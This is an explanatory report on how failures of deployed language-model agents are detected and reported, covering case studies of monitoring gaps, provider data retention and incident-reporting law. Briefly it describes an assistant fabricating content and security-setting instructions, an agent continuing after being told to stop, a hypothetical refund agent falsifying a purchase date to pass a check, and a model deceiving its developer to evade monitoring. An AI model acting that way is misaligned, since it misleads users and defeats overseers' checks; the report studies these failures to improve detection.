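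Part of the reason is that these alerts have no standard response. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that teams with older machine-learning systems could often respond to a drift alert by retraining the model on new data. Most deployers of language models rent the model and can't retrain it, so they have to investigate before they know what to change.

The person who gets the alert may also be the wrong one to investigate. One practitioner said the employer, the vendor, the users and the technical staff all care about different aspects of quality. At the retailer, an on-call engineer can deal with a judge that has stopped receiving tool results, but may not know whether a promise about shoes breaks the returns policy. An alert about such a promise should go to the returns supervisor, and an alert about overpayments should also go to finance.

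Van der Maden and colleagues suggest working out in advance how each part of the system is most likely to fail, how the team will detect the failure and what the team can adjust. For each alert, the retailer could also name the person responsible, the number of conversations to read and the failure rate at which staff take over refunds from the agent. Even then, people may stop responding if most alerts are false, for example if a supervisor has to read 34 flagged conversations to find one real failure.

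## What monitoring caught and missed in running systems

Tests on planted faults can measure a scorer precisely, but they don't show how the scorer, the alerts and the staff work together in a product that people use. A few companies and individuals have published records of this, and some include who noticed each failure and how long it took.

### A food-ordering agent

Lumivate makes an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat for brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, applies dietary restrictions and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. In *Catching One in Five*, Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei of Lumivate compared the faults that the agent's automatic checks caught with those that people found by reading.

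The product was live, but a program, rather than real customers, generated the conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. They were in English and Mandarin, had five to nine customer messages each, and favoured awkward situations such as cancellations and complicated dietary needs.

An LLM judge passed or failed each conversation on understanding of the request, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note describing a suspected bug. The verdict that could block a release came from a separate gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The gate never used the judge's scores or notes.

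In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, and the gate had flagged none. Because these samples are small, the true share caught could be from 6% to 55% in the first batch and from 0% to 14% in the second. The paper credits the gate with the two catches. But judging by the conversation numbers, the smaller batch appears to be part of the larger one, where the gate flagged nothing, so the catches probably came from the judge's log of low scores.

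The judge's notes described more faults than the gate's record suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote suspected-bug notes on 125. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as describing faults in the cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The judge had no category for either, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". In one type of conversation, for example, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge's verdict went under brand voice, although handling this request safely has little to do with tone.

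None of the 125 notes reached the gate. But in an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. The retailer's refund judge has an `other_problem` label that would suit such notes, but it would be just as useless if nobody read it and no alert depended on it.

Sending every note to the gate might instead have caused many false alarms. Two annotators read 80 of the generated conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so together they identified 16 faulty conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 125 of the 220 conversations (57%). If 20% of the 220 were also faulty, at least 81 of those notes were on conversations that both annotators would have passed. The paper concludes that the judge often detects the defect, but a judge that wrote notes on 57% of conversations at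 random would also have a note on about 57% of the faulty ones.

The annotators could have missed faults as well. *Capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many. Multiplying the two annotators' counts and dividing by the overlap (15 × 9 / 8) gives an estimated total of about 17 faulty conversations. The annotators found 16 between them, so they missed perhaps one. This assumes that the two annotators' misses are independent of each other, and the estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

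The result of 0 out of 23 depends on one analyst's reading. The generated conversations also contained an unusually large share of the faults the gate was worst at catching, so its recall might be higher on ordinary traffic. The finding that the judge was not connected to the gate is more reliable, because the researchers confirmed it in the software.

### Silent failures in a personal assistant

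Wu's personal assistant, which invented the "Hugging Face platform crisis", was in daily use. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator stayed normal. At the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks on its rules and configuration.

The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 60-day case, the operating system had been blocking a backup to an external disk. Several of the tools Wu used to investigate were also blocked, and their empty output was recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

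In the 13-hour case, the assistant recorded a task's completion in a file whose name the surrounding software treated specially. Because of that file, the software instructed the model to answer with a code word if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word from outgoing messages. The user therefore received no replies, although every component worked as designed.

The invented crisis was one of four incidents in which errors or misplaced information led to plausible but false text. In another, the software stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model wrote that it was following up on the alert and gave invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, the model received a list of research papers related to the user's project and reported a software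 release that had never happened. In the fourth, a model call failed, and a backup script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and falsely recorded that a model had written it. Wu writes in the summary that these four incidents went unnoticed for hours to days, but in the description of the weekly review that it went unnoticed for weeks.

A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the 22 failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived. Wu began spending 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did. The tests found almost none of the 22, partly because Wu chose only silent incidents, which excluded any fault that a test had caught.

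Wu also compared the first 15 incidents with the checks that existed before each one. Those checks would have fully caught none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. For 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would wholly or partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. Automatic checks in this system were therefore better at stopping old failures from returning than at finding new ones.

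For months, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check did not fire. The retailer can test its alerts the same way, by sending a few planted failures through the whole monitoring system and confirming that the right person gets an alert.

The study covers one system and depends on that system's only human operator, who also read its output. Most customers would be less attentive, so the 70% figure may not apply to a business. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system and write the incident reports. The study leaves out ordinary failures that were immediately obvious, so it cannot show what share of all failures are silent. It also omits failures that nobody had noticed by June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

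### Trying to automate the reader

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an automatic observer that checks the assistant's output every day for invented content. It works in two stages:

1. Five rules in code look for signs from past incidents, such as an error code in a news digest or the same filler sentence three times.
2. If a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the text and must quote its evidence. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text.

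The rules caught all six known examples of invented or empty content and flagged none of four sound outputs. Wu wrote the rules from the same incidents, so this result is weaker than it looks. The rules caught none of four new kinds of fabrication, such as a claim that a conference had accepted a paper. That claim looks normal because it contains no error code or odd repetition.

The test did not include the judge, but the judge would not have helped in normal operation because it runs only when a rule fires. This design requires no model calls on a day without flags, but it also means the judge can't catch anything the rules miss.

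The observer could not have caught most of the assistant's past failures. Of 24 incidents, 3 left all their evidence in the text it reads and 5 left some there. The other 16 left no text for it to judge, as when a scheduled job never ran.

In a trial run, the observer wrongly flagged star ratings as repeated filler. Wu corrected the rule, and the observer then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without flagging anything. Wu switched it to live mode in late July and set the criteria for judging the live test before looking at the data. The observer gave no verdicts in the 12 days of data from the planned two-week test, so Wu reported its precision as undefined instead of presenting the lack of false alarms as a success.

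The observer kept running, and by 5 October it had 56 more daily records without a verdict. During that period, a person was again the first to find a problem in the assistant's output. On 18 August, Wu read a nightly summary and found that the model had invented a credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. No rule covered either error, so Wu wrote one the same day.

Wu also found a much older failure by chance in September. For about five months, two jobs had been passing options that the note-saving program did not recognise. The program discarded the content, saved the name of an option instead and reported success. This produced 327 useless notes, which fed into the assistant's weekly reviews and nightly summaries. The observer did not read those notes, so it could not catch the fault.

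The observer had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact report and called the document incomplete because the excerpt ended mid-word. In another, its test suite added made-up failures to the live score history for about two months. When Wu turned on live mode, the reports wrongly stated that verdicts now affected quality scores. The software added verdicts only after it had prepared the scoring request, so they would have had no effect.

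The observer's ordinary operation revealed none of the ten. Wu found most of them by auditing the code, checking the data before switching to live mode, or doubting something the observer had reported. A deployer that automates trace reading therefore still needs someone to check the automated reader. Wu concludes that automation can take over the search for known problems, leaving people more time to look for new ones.

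### How common silence is in public incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents from multiple systems (53%) as silent. The incidents come from court records, regulators' documents, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. Bajaj gives no procedure for searching these sources, and the collection favours failures that caused documented harm. The 53% excludes another 14 incidents, which are composites of anonymised business failures.

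Some of the 36 did not involve a language model. One concerns the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches, and another concerns Waymo's self-driving cars. The 53% is therefore not specific to LLM applications, let alone to those with the monitoring tools that deployers now use.

Bajaj also defines "silent" in two ways. One requires that an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed the failure weeks or months later. The other requires only that no alert fired and that someone found the failure by one of those routes. Under the second definition, a failure that is obvious to users can still count as silent. In March 2023, for example, developers on public forums reported changes in GPT-4's behaviour about a week after the changes began, and Bajaj classes this as silent. Court records and press reports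 seldom establish whether an alert fired inside a company, so some of the labels are probably guesses.

Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation itself, a category that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent. Bajaj assigned all the labels alone. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed on the type of failure in every one, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Another reason for caution is an error in the reference list, where one entry has the identifier of Wu's June study but a different title, year and authors.

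Silent failures are evidently common among documented cases of harm, but the retailer can't infer from the figure what share of its own failures will be silent.

### Who noticed first at Anthropic and Microsoft

Users noticed a decline in the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes in the software and settings around the model.

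| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Users' reports |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Users' reports |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | A broader evaluation, run while investigating users' reports |

Users noticed the problems before they ended. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

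Monitoring failed differently in each case. Anthropic had tested the lower reasoning effort and knew it made the model slightly less capable, but expected users to prefer the faster responses. Most of the early complaints showed that this was more a misjudgement than a failure to measure.

The deletion bug is a clearer example of a missed fault. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and internal use all failed to catch it. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty code changes along with the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

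The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. If complaints rise without an obvious cause, the retailer could test a long set of instructions the same way.

In a similar incident earlier, in 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Many users complained, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes and deployed fixes by 12 September, about five weeks after the problems began.

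Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final result would pass such a run, even though the user experiences both the mistake and the recovery. The company's privacy controls also made the reports harder to investigate. Deployers that turn off content capture face the same difficulty.

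Such a change would probably be harder to trace for a deployer that rents a model than for Anthropic, which makes the model, the product and many of the evaluations.

Microsoft's records show that monitoring works much better for technical faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of them and missed the rest, although all 156 involved a server error code. The 74% figure therefore doesn't cover wrong answers that a server returns as successes.

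*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is older but covers a wider range of failures, drawing on Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Of the severe incidents analysed in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor replies or a faulty content filter, and users often reported these. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports for generative AI and 3.8% for other services.

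Almost half of Microsoft's generative-AI services were still in development or preview at the time, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also cover different services and severities, so the higher rate of automatic detection in 2025 doesn't show that monitoring improved.

### Successes, and why few become public

Monitoring has also caught behavioural failures, though mostly where customers had little chance to notice them first. The continuity score exposed Pandey and Singh's gateway fault in a stress test with simulated users, so no customer could have complained first. The score fell from almost perfect with five simultaneous conversations to about 28% with 100. Some requests contained fragments of other users' conversations, which in a real business would also be a privacy breach.

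Wu's first automated reviewer, a language model that criticised the previous day's output, found several real declines in quality, including a fabrication. The user had already received that output but may not have noticed anything wrong. Anthropic's broader evaluation found the harmful instruction four days after release, but users' complaints had prompted the investigation.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied agent failures that nobody had planted, using checks that cost far less than an LLM judge. A check for whether the agent had completed its task caught all seven runs in which it stopped without reporting a problem. Monitors that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's steps caught only one of three fabrications. Both samples are very small.

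Publication bias affects the record of both successes and failures. A deployer that catches a fault within an hour usually has no need to explain it publicly. Vendors have a reason to publicise successful catches, and they can choose the best ones. Failures become public when users complain loudly, a court or regulator gets involved, or a researcher studies them. Failures that nobody has noticed are missing from the record. Pandey and Singh point out that public bug reports also over-represent faults that cause visible errors, because engineers investigate those first. Their own catalogue includes no failures in model behaviour because they found no report of one with enough evidence.

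Counting published successes and failures therefore can't show how well monitoring works. The retailer can learn more from its own incident log. For each failure, it should record when the problem began, when it was first detected, and whether a customer, an employee or an alert detected it. Staff should keep recording customers' reports after an alert has fired, because it is useful to know which problems both customers and alerts detected.

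Suppose alerts identify 12 failures in one year and people identify 15, with 6 in common. The retailer then knows of 21 failures. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is 12 × 15 / 6, or 30, which suggests that about nine went unnoticed. The real number could be much higher, because alerts and people are likely to miss some of the same failures, such as refunds that are too large.

### Which steps can detect each kind of failure

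The table matches the six kinds of failure with the methods most likely to detect them. The ratings show how strong the evidence is that a method works, so a method with a weak rating may still be useful.

| Kind of failure | Most useful way to detect it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | Server monitoring and the error fields in traces | Strong for faults with an error code: monitoring detected about 74% of severe incidents studied by Ranganathan and colleagues. Weak for faults that the server records as successes. |
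| Faults visible in one reply | An LLM judge with the policy and tool results; guardrails for insults and personal data | Mixed, and mostly from laboratory tests. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 18% of invented promises. |
| Faults visible only across turns | A judge or person who reads the whole conversation alongside the order records | Weak. Human review of generated conversations found 23 defects that the gate missed in *Catching One in Five*, but nobody has shown that a better judge would catch them. |
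| Faults in an agent's steps | Code checks on tool calls, with content capture on | Good in laboratory tests, with little from live traffic. Rules caught every skipped eligibility check in Mohammadi's test, and a completion check caught 7 of 7 early stops in Dubey's. |
| Gradual changes in quality | The same test cases run regularly, charts of scored samples, and users' complaints | Weak in live products. Statistical alerts work in simulations, but users noticed first in both of Anthropic's incidents. |
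| Conduct that passes for good work | Comparison with records outside the trace, and people who read the output | Very weak for automatic detection. Wu's rules caught 6 of 6 known patterns and 0 of 4 new ones. |

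## Who outside the firm learns of a failure

Suppose the retailer's code check finds that the refund agent paid without checking eligibility in 10,000 conversations last month. Order records show that 600 of those customers were not entitled to a refund, so at $80 each the fault cost about $48,000. An engineer notices that the fault began on the day the retailer switched to a newer model, and stops it by making the refund tool reject any payment without a prior eligibility check.

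The model provider could use this finding to improve the model, and other businesses could use it to test their own agents. But most of it will stay inside the retailer unless someone there decides to share it.

### What the model provider can see

Each model call sends the provider the conversation so far, the retailer's instructions and its list of tools. In a faulty conversation, the model requests a refund without the eligibility check those instructions require. Anyone who read the conversation and instructions could spot the fault, but providers keep the text for a limited time and seldom read it.

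OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic deletes API text within 30 days but can keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag a breach of its usage policy, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts for abuse monitoring only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and then for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

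Some failures take longer than this to detect. The silent failures in Wu's assistant lasted up to 60 days. A retailer that took 60 days to find the refund fault would have to supply the early conversations itself.

Some deployers have a *zero data retention* agreement with their provider, which discards the text after returning the reply. OpenAI must approve each customer, and Anthropic arranges it through its sales team. Both make exceptions, such as when the law requires them to keep data.

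The newest models come with stricter conditions. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default for the six models listed in its *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this overrides any existing zero-retention agreement with the customer. Anthropic is temporarily offering some customers zero retention with its Fable models for internal business applications, which might not include an agent that serves shoppers. It is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

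The model developer's access to conversations also depends on where the deployer rents the model. If the retailer uses an ordinary Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic has no access to the conversations. If it uses Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud, Google requires the retailer to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

Even when a provider has the text, it mostly looks for customers who misuse the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when a safety system has flagged a conversation. A refund without an eligibility check breaks the retailer's rules but not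 Anthropic's, so there is no reason for such a system to flag it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews monitoring that comes closer to the retailer's problem. Automated checks would run across related interactions, partly to detect an agent that keeps acting after a user has told it to stop. A refund agent that pays before a required check has arguably exceeded its authority too, although OpenAI does not use that example. If the monitoring flagged the refund agent, OpenAI would see only the category and severity of the alert. The retailer would receive the full alert and could choose whether to share the conversation.

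The table divides the retailer's finding into parts and shows which ones the provider could work out alone.

| Part of the finding | Could the provider discover it unaided? |
|---|---|
| The model requested a refund without requesting an eligibility check | Yes, while it still has the conversation |
| The retailer's procedure required the check | Yes, if the agent's instructions mention it |
| No check took place | No. The retailer's own software might have run one before calling the model |
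| 600 of the customers were not entitled to a refund | No. The evidence is in the retailer's order records |
| The fault affected 10,000 conversations | Only by searching the retailer's traffic for this particular fault |
| It began when the retailer changed models | Partly. The provider can see which of its models answered, but not what else the retailer changed that day |
| A rule in the refund tool stopped the payments | No |

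The provider can therefore see what the model did but can't easily tell that it was a failure without a judgment from someone who knows the retailer's systems.

### Telling the provider

When a shopper clicks thumbs-down on the refund agent, the rating goes to the retailer, because the retailer built the chat window. The provider's feedback buttons are in its own products.

Even there, the report may leave out the evidence. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that clicking thumbs up or down in its apps sends the company the whole conversation, which it may keep for five years and use for training. The report excludes raw content from connected tools unless someone has copied it into the conversation, and those tool results are much of the evidence for a fault like the skipped check. Anthropic also separates feedback from the customer's identity before using it. This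 protects privacy but would make it hard for a researcher to ask the customer what the order record showed. Administrators of business accounts can turn the buttons off.

The retailer's engineers can instead file a support ticket or write to an account manager. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement and its version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, both let OpenAI use customers' feedback without restriction or payment. The feedback clause doesn't oblige OpenAI to reply, fix the fault or warn other customers.

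Another option is to share traffic in bulk. None of the three providers trains on business customers' API data without permission. Customers can give that permission through, for example, Anthropic's Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic train on whatever they submit. A retailer that joined would share all 1,000,000 conversations, with no labels to show which 10,000 were faulty. Training on this unlabeled data might even teach a model that skipping the check is normal.

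A short test case would be more useful to the provider than either a rating or a month of traffic. The retailer could write a conversation with an invented customer and order, and attach the instructions, the tool definitions, the model's exact name and the sequence of calls it expected. It should also state how often the fault occurs, because an engineer who didn't know the rate might try the case five times, see no fault and close the ticket. If the agent skips the check in 5% of the 200,000 conversations that end in a refund each month, a provider that reran a typical case 60 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, but only a 40% chance with ten reruns.

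The test case contains no customer data, so the retailer can send it even if it has a zero-retention agreement. But preparing it takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time, and the retailer has already stopped the overpayments. If the retailer had bought the agent from a software company instead of building it, that company would also have to pass the report on.

### What the observability vendor learns

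A retailer that runs open-source tracing software on its own machines sends the tracing vendor nothing. If the retailer uses a hosted service with content capture on, the vendor may have the best record of the failure outside the firm. The vendor's servers would hold the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and the failed score from the code check, while the model provider does not have that score.

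Vendors that store this record for customers don't necessarily study it, and the data they publish contains very little about behaviour. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers, up to March 2026. Its seven findings cover the choice of provider, the slow retirement of old models, the use of agent frameworks, the make-up and caching of prompts, the length of inputs, failed model calls, and how many services an agent calls.

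Only one of Datadog's findings concerns failure, and it counts model calls that returned an error. In February, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded a rate limit. In March, the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors, nearly 8.4 million. The March figures imply that Datadog had records of at least a billion model calls that month.

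The refund agent's fault would leave Datadog's error rate unchanged. It might slightly improve the other figures, because a run that skips the eligibility check needs three model calls instead of four and uses fewer tokens.

Datadog based its findings on metrics and metadata. It estimated each message's token count from its character count to avoid collecting sensitive text. A vendor that avoids collecting such text can't report what customers' agents said, but it could publish the agents' evaluation scores, which needn't contain any text. Datadog gives no pass rates, though it calls online evaluation critical for understanding quality and safety in production.

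Such rates would be hard to compare between businesses because each customer writes its own tests. A 97% pass rate at one business might reflect stricter tests than a 99% rate at another. Changes within each business would be more informative. If 200 customers switched to the same new model and the pass rate on their existing tests fell at 150 of them, the model would be a likely cause, provided they hadn't changed their judges at the same time. Datadog found that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models, so many could also compare models on their own traffic. A vendor with scores from hundreds of customers is well placed to do this analysis and would need to publish only the totals.

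### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties to report what a deployed AI system has done, but most apply only to *high-risk* systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Handling headphone refunds is not a listed use, so the retailer has no duty to report its finding under these rules.

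Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A business that builds a high-risk agent on another company's model can therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer, while the model's developer has separate duties.

| Who | Duty for a high-risk system | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Article 26) | Monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider | While using it |
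| Deployer (Article 26) | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Tell the provider about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Provider (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance, including data from deployers | Throughout the system's life |
| Provider (Article 73) | Report a serious incident to the national authority | Within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the cases below |

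A *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The 15-day reporting limit falls to ten days for a death, and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

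Suppose the retailer also offered payment by instalments and used an agent to assess customers' creditworthiness. That agent would be high-risk. Rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity would count as a serious incident, but skipping an affordability check and lending money to people who could not repay it might still not count as one.

Logs kept under the six-month rule have to make it possible to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't generally require them to contain the text of conversations. A deployer might comply by keeping six months of tool names and timings, which would reveal a skipped check but not an invented promise. Data-protection law can also require earlier deletion. Still, six months is far longer than the 30 days for which a model provider typically keeps API text, so the deployer can't rely on the provider to keep the logs.

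An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Articles 72 and 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 26, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Chapter III also sets out which systems are high-risk, so a duty to report on such systems may have little effect until that chapter applies.

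The European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It was due to publish the final guidance after the consultation closed in November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

Companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records. A model provider can report only what it hears about, and Article 55 doesn't require a business that pays to use its model to tell it anything. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers are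 therefore meant to follow the news and incident databases, and to tell businesses that build on their models about any direct channel for reports. The refund fault would be far too minor to count as a serious incident.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports, but only from companies that train the most advanced models. A retailer that pays to use such a model has no duty under either law. California gives a developer 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

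California's definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

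The provision on deception comes closest of any in these laws to covering conduct that looks like good work. If the refund agent had knowingly entered a false purchase date to pass the eligibility check, it would have deceived the retailer. The law concerns deception of the model's developer, though, and an $80 refund shows no risk of catastrophe. The developer might still want to know, since the same tendency could matter more in another setting, but the retailer would have to volunteer the information.

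California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. An employee of the retailer could use this reporting channel, but only for an incident that meets the definition.

### Rules for medicine, finance and personal data

Rules for medical devices come closest to what a monitoring team would want, because they require someone outside the manufacturer to tell it about serious harm. In the United States, if a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days. The hospital must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but a manufacturer that learns of one must report it if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

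In the EU, medical device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. This is one of the few legal duties that a gradual decline in quality could trigger. The duty covers AI only if the AI is a medical device or part of one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major IT incidents. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the AI Act requires a further report from these firms only if an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory lending. If a bank's AI agent misquotes a fee while every system works as designed, the error would probably fall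 outside both sets of rules.

The retailer does have one reporting duty that an agent could easily trigger. If the agent reads out another customer's address, that may be a personal-data breach under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The retailer must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The report would describe the data and the people affected, but it need not name the model or explain why the model produced the address.

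Most of the failures described so far trigger none of these duties, including the skipped eligibility check, the invented replacement offer, the misquoted returns window, and the rise in wrongful refusals from 4% to 7%. A customer who was wrongly refused can complain or sue, and a consumer-protection agency can investigate, but the retailer generally doesn't have to report itself. No one outside the retailer has a right to the monthly failure rate.

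### Incident databases and published accounts

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit and gathers news stories and submissions from the public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which scans the news for incidents. Both collections therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

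The 233 incidents cover every kind of AI, including deepfakes and self-driving cars, while the invented retailer alone would have 600 wrongful payments in a month. A rise in the yearly count could mean more failures, more AI in use or more press interest. The database doesn't include the total number of conversations, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Accounts detailed enough to test a monitoring product are even rarer. Le Jeune and colleagues collected 68 conversations documenting failures by real chatbots.

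One refund dispute did become public, through a tribunal. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The decision records the chatbot's words and the policy they contradicted, but it doesn't identify the software, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Nobody could use the decision to find out which other chatbots might make the same mistake, or how many other customers got the same answer. The 600 people whom the refund agent wrongly paid have no reason to go to a tribunal.

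A postmortem, an account of a failure written by the people who run the system, can contain much more. Wu published all 22 postmortems from the assistant study. Each has a timeline, a diagram of the chain of causes and an explanation of why the failure happened when it did. Each also separates what triggered the failure, what let it spread and what hid it. For the refund agent, the switch of model triggered the fault, the payment tool let it spread by paying without proof of a check, and it stayed hidden because each step ended without an error.

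Several groups have proposed standard contents for incident reports. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. News reports seldom include any of these. The paper also recommends that developers and deployers keep this information so they can provide it after an incident. Wu suggests adding fields for how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The OECD has published a common reporting framework meant to make incidents from different countries comparable.

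*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for when outsiders find flaws in general-purpose AI models: a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to send each report to every company that the flaw might affect. The last is especially relevant to the refund fault. If the cause is in the model, every business that uses it for similar work may have the same problem. If the cause is in a popular agent framework, telling only the model provider won't reach the people who can fix it.

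Reports could also be confidential. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and others describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. In 2024, the research organisation MITRE began a scheme through which companies can exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

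The aviation model only partly applies here. It works because the regulator can offer reporters protection from a penalty. The retailer faces no penalty from an AI regulator for the refund fault. It worries more about customers, investors and competitors, and no agency can promise how they will react. Removing the retailer's name would help more, but a description of an unusual product and procedure may still identify it.

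### Reasons to report and reasons to stay quiet

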